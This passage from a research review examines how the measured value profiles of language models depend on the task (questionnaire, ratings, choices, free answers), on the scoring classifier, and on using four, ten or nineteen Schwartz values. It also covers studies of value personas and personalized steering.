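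For the 17 configurations with complete data, the typical correlation between a model's orderings of values was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. The questionnaire and the free answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04 in the 14 configurations that had both.

The table ranks the ten values by average score. The number of configurations averaged ranges from 14 for the questionnaire to 34 for free answers.

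| Value | PVQ-40 | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Universalism falls from second place in the questionnaire to ninth in the free answers, while conformity rises from ninth to third. This is partly because a questionnaire covers every value, while a free answer expresses only those that the situation brings up. The scoring program detected universalism in only 4.5% of the answers, though it scored nearly all of those as supporting the value. There is little reason to mention nature or world peace in advice about a divorce, for example, even if the model rates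 them highly in the questionnaire.

Scoring four values would have hidden most of these differences. Averaging the basic values into four, with hedonism in openness to change, gives the same order for the ratings, choices and free answers: conservation, self-transcendence, openness to change and self-enhancement. With ten values, the same averages correlate at only 0.83, 0.55 and 0.58. The fall of universalism also nearly disappears with four values. Self-transcendence drops only from first place in the questionnaire to second in the free answers, because benevolence rises while universalism falls.

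With only four values, conservation still ranks third in the questionnaire and first in every other task. The four-value scores therefore show a difference between self-report and behaviour, but they don't show that the other tasks also differ from one another on achievement and self-direction.

The choices are fairly consistent with the ratings. In the ten configurations that passed all of the researchers' checks, a model typically chose the response it had rated higher 73% of the time, counting ties as half. But the order of the two options affected the choices in all 18 configurations where the team could test it properly, so a study that uses only one order may record the wrong preference.

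Models also strongly preferred their own answers to the prepared responses. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the prepared response) to 1 (always choosing their own), the median was 0.79 across the 17 configurations that met the criteria. When one of the options is a model's own text, the model's choice may reflect familiar wording more than values.

### How the scoring program changes the profile

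To turn texts into value scores, Chetvergov and colleagues first had a language model extract statements that express a value. ValueLlama, trained for this purpose, then judged which of the ten values each statement supported or opposed. They also used ValueLlama to score the prepared responses, so its errors affect the profiles from ratings, choices and free answers, but not the questionnaire profile. These shared errors could make the results of the three tasks look more alike than they are.

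They compared this method with four others. In one, they gave the same extracted statements to a version of DeBERTa that recognizes the nineteen refined values, then grouped its labels into ten. Changing the scoring program moved universalism from ninth place to first, further than switching from a questionnaire to free text had. For the typical configuration, the two programs' value rankings correlated at only 0.39, and the programs gave the same top value in 18% of configurations.

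DeBERTa detects whether a text mentions a value, so an answer that criticizes the pursuit of power can count towards power. ValueLlama also considers whether the text supports or opposes the value, but it found no value in 47% of the free answers. The researchers examined eight answers where ValueLlama found no value but DeBERTa found a strong one, and all eight contained an explicit statement about a value. Some were about responsibility for the environment, which belongs to universalism.

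Grouping nineteen labels into ten values can also favour some values over others. Universalism has three of the refined labels, while achievement and tradition have one each. If a program adds up the label scores or takes the highest, a value with more labels has more chances to score highly. When the researchers applied DeBERTa directly to sentences, the top three values were security, conformity and benevolence, which have two labels each, and the bottom two were achievement and tradition. The subjects of the answers could also explain this pattern. Averaging the labels for each value, as the PVQ-RR scoring does, would show how much of the pattern comes from the grouping.

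A check against human judgement doesn't settle which profile is right. Three annotators labelled the values in 200 answers and agreed only moderately. The team calculated how often each program gave a higher score to a value that most annotators found than to one they did not. Chance would give 50%. The rate was 59% for ValueLlama and 78% for DeBERTa with the extracted statements. A third program, FULCRA, reached 89% on the 91 answers it had scored, but it usually gives its top two values almost identical scores, which makes it a poor guide to priorities.

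Chetvergov and colleagues required usable value scores for at least 80% of the material in each dataset before treating two profiles as the same. No configuration met this standard, so they present the correlations involving these profiles as exploratory. The finding that ratings predict choices is more secure because it doesn't depend on any scoring program.

### Errors within a basic value and between basic values

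Coarser scoring corrects a classifier's mistake only if it merges the values the classifier confused. If the classifier labels a sentence about wealth as dominance, scoring with ten values removes the error because both count as power. If it labels the sentence as achievement, the error remains with ten values and disappears only with four.

*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) reports that its models confused some of the nineteen refined values that share a higher-order value, such as dominance and resources, and some that don't, such as self-direction of action and achievement. The models were somewhat more likely to confuse neighbouring values, but the link was weak. The correlation between confusion and distance on the circle was −0.18 after adjusting for how often each value was involved in errors.

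Merging nineteen values into ten can't remove many of these confusions. Nineteen values form 171 pairs, and only eight of them are within one basic value, with three in universalism and one in each of the other five divided values. The ten pairs that the models confused most, relative to how common the values were, were 3.3 steps apart on average. Two parts of the same basic value are never more than two steps apart, so several of those ten pairs must involve two different basic values.

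Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a classifier to detect the nineteen values in English sentences and tested it on 14,569 of them. Only 19% of the values it wrongly added were within two steps of a value the sentence expressed. Merging the nineteen values into ten could therefore remove at most 19% of these false labels, and probably fewer, because most values within two steps of each other belong to different basic values.

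About half of the false labels were on the far side of the circle, at least eight steps from every true value. This figure may include labels on sentences that express no value, which make up nearly half of the test sentences. Such a sentence has no true values, so any label on it meets the definition automatically. A separate count for sentences that do express a value would show how often the classifier mistakes a value for its opposite.

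Other errors occur even when a text clearly expresses one value. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify the value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten basic values. Two other models had agreed on the label for each text, and at least one of two human annotators chose the same label for 95% of them. The 20 models in the main analysis picked the right value 68% of the time. Half of the errors were between neighbouring values, twice the share expected from the models' general preference for certain labels.

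These texts have only ten labels, so every error confuses one basic value with another, and merging nineteen values into ten wouldn't remove any of them. Merging the ten into four would remove some of the most common errors. For example, models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but made the reverse mistake on only 2.9% of the benevolence texts. Both values belong to self-transcendence, so confusing them doesn't change a four-value profile. The same is true when a model labels a tradition text as conformity.

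More than half of the models' labelling errors (55.5%) crossed from one higher-order value to another, such as reading a text about protection as one about power. Overall, the models' labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0 and self-transcendence by 1.8. A researcher who uses language models to label another model's writing could mistake this labelling bias for a preference for openness in the model that wrote the text. The size and direction of the errors also varied between labelling models, so switching from one to another between two measurements could look like drift in the measured model's values. Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B, for example, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

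### Using the value circle to correct labels

Yeste and Rosso also tried to improve their classifier by using the order of the nineteen values on the circle. A classifier normally accepts each value whose probability passes a threshold, regardless of the others. Their decoder, which runs after the classifier, scores whole sets of labels instead. It sums the evidence for the labels in a set, adds up to 0.1 for each pair of neighbouring values and subtracts 0.2 for each pair of opposite ones.

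The evidence for a label is its log odds minus the threshold. If a sentence strongly expresses dominance and the evidence for dependability is only 0.15, the penalty for combining opposites outweighs that evidence and the decoder drops dependability. If the evidence for resources is −0.05, just short of the threshold, the bonus for being next to dominance can lead the decoder to include resources.

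The decoder changed the labels of only about 2.5% of the test sentences. The share of false labels on the opposite side of the circle fell from 50.9% to 50.7%, and the share close to a true value rose from 19.1% to 19.5%. The labels' accuracy barely changed, partly because Yeste and Rosso considered only settings that kept it close to its previous level. A random order of the values produced almost none of the improvement in their overall measure of consistency with the circle, so Schwartz's order does contain useful information. But the decoder makes the remaining errors slightly more plausible without making the profile noticeably more accurate.

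The decoder also makes the theory harder to test, because it discourages labels that conflict on the circle. If a researcher then finds that opposite values rarely occur together, that result is partly due to the decoder's own rule.

### Instilling a value and testing behaviour

Broad scores might still be good enough if they predict what a model does. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, told seven models to imagine being a person who cares greatly about one of the ten basic values. Each model then answered the PVQ-40 and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality. The researchers correlated the value scores with the behaviour scores and compared the pattern with results from human studies.

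| Questionnaire | Average agreement with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Charity game (keeping money or giving it) | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.73 |
| Personality | 0.64 |
| Choice of causes to donate to | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 |

The models reproduced much of the human pattern with only ten values. About 53% of people have no single dominant value, so the simulated groups included runs with no assigned value to resemble a human population. Llama 3 8B had the weakest result, with agreement of about zero on helping and sharing.

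This is evidence that a model can work out how a person with a given value would behave. But the prompt influenced both sets of answers, so the result doesn't show that a model's ordinary value scores predict its own behaviour. Most of the behaviour measures are also self-reports. Song and colleagues found that personas shifted questionnaire answers in a human direction but didn't do the same for response probabilities, so a model told to value benevolence might describe itself as generous and still write much the same advice as before.

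The study also can't show whether ten scores predict better than four or worse than nineteen. Its power prompt mentions status, control over people and control over resources, so we can't tell which of them affected the charity game. Choices between donation causes would be a good test of whether finer scores help. Someone who cares about nature but not about tolerance might support a wildlife fund and ignore a refugee charity, but a single universalism score would predict the same interest in both. A version of the study with the PVQ-RR and separate prompts for the refined values could test this.

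In another experiment, Yehudai and colleagues gave the models more information about values by showing them a completed PVQ-40 instead of the one-value description. Average agreement with the human pattern fell from 0.59 to 0.42, though four of the seven models did almost as well or slightly better.

### Steering with nineteen values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a person's nineteen value scores to adapt a model's advice to them. They chose 152 widely differing profiles from the PVQ-RR results of 959 Americans and created 1,501 situations in which two values conflict. For each person and situation, a classifier rated the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1, and they multiplied this rating by the person's centred score for that value. They told Llama 3.1 8B to emphasize the two values with the highest products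 and to play down relevant values that the person rated below average.

A separate model scored the values in each piece of advice. The researchers then correlated the ranking of those values with the person's own ranking, using only values relevant to the situation.

| Information or training given to the model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| User's age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
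| Full nineteen-value profile | 0.29 |
| Selected values only | 0.37 |
| Selected values, plus training on each value | 0.52 |

The full profile of nineteen scores worked less well than the selected values alone, even though it includes them. The full set was useful mainly for picking the few values that mattered for a question. With the strongest method, however, another model's rating of the logic in the advice fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Human ratings fell less, from 4.1 to 3.9.

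The gains partly depend on the model that scored the advice. Its ratings correlated at 0.48 with human readers' ratings. When people compared advice written with and without the selected values, they noticed the intended emphasis, but the difference was only 0.19 points on a six-point scale.

Advice for people who cared most about achievement, dominance or resources was the hardest to adapt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these priorities conflict with the cautious, helpful manner that developers train into models. If so, a model's default profile would limit how well it can express somebody else's.

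With this selection method, using ten values instead of nineteen could lead to worse advice. Suppose a user scores +1.0 on resources and −1.2 on dominance, and asks about a better-paid job with nobody to manage. With nineteen values, the model would emphasize money and play down authority, as the user would want. With ten, the two scores would average to −0.1 for power, so the model would play down both authority and money. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not compare ten values with nineteen, but they could by averaging the refined scores in the same 152 profiles before selecting the values.
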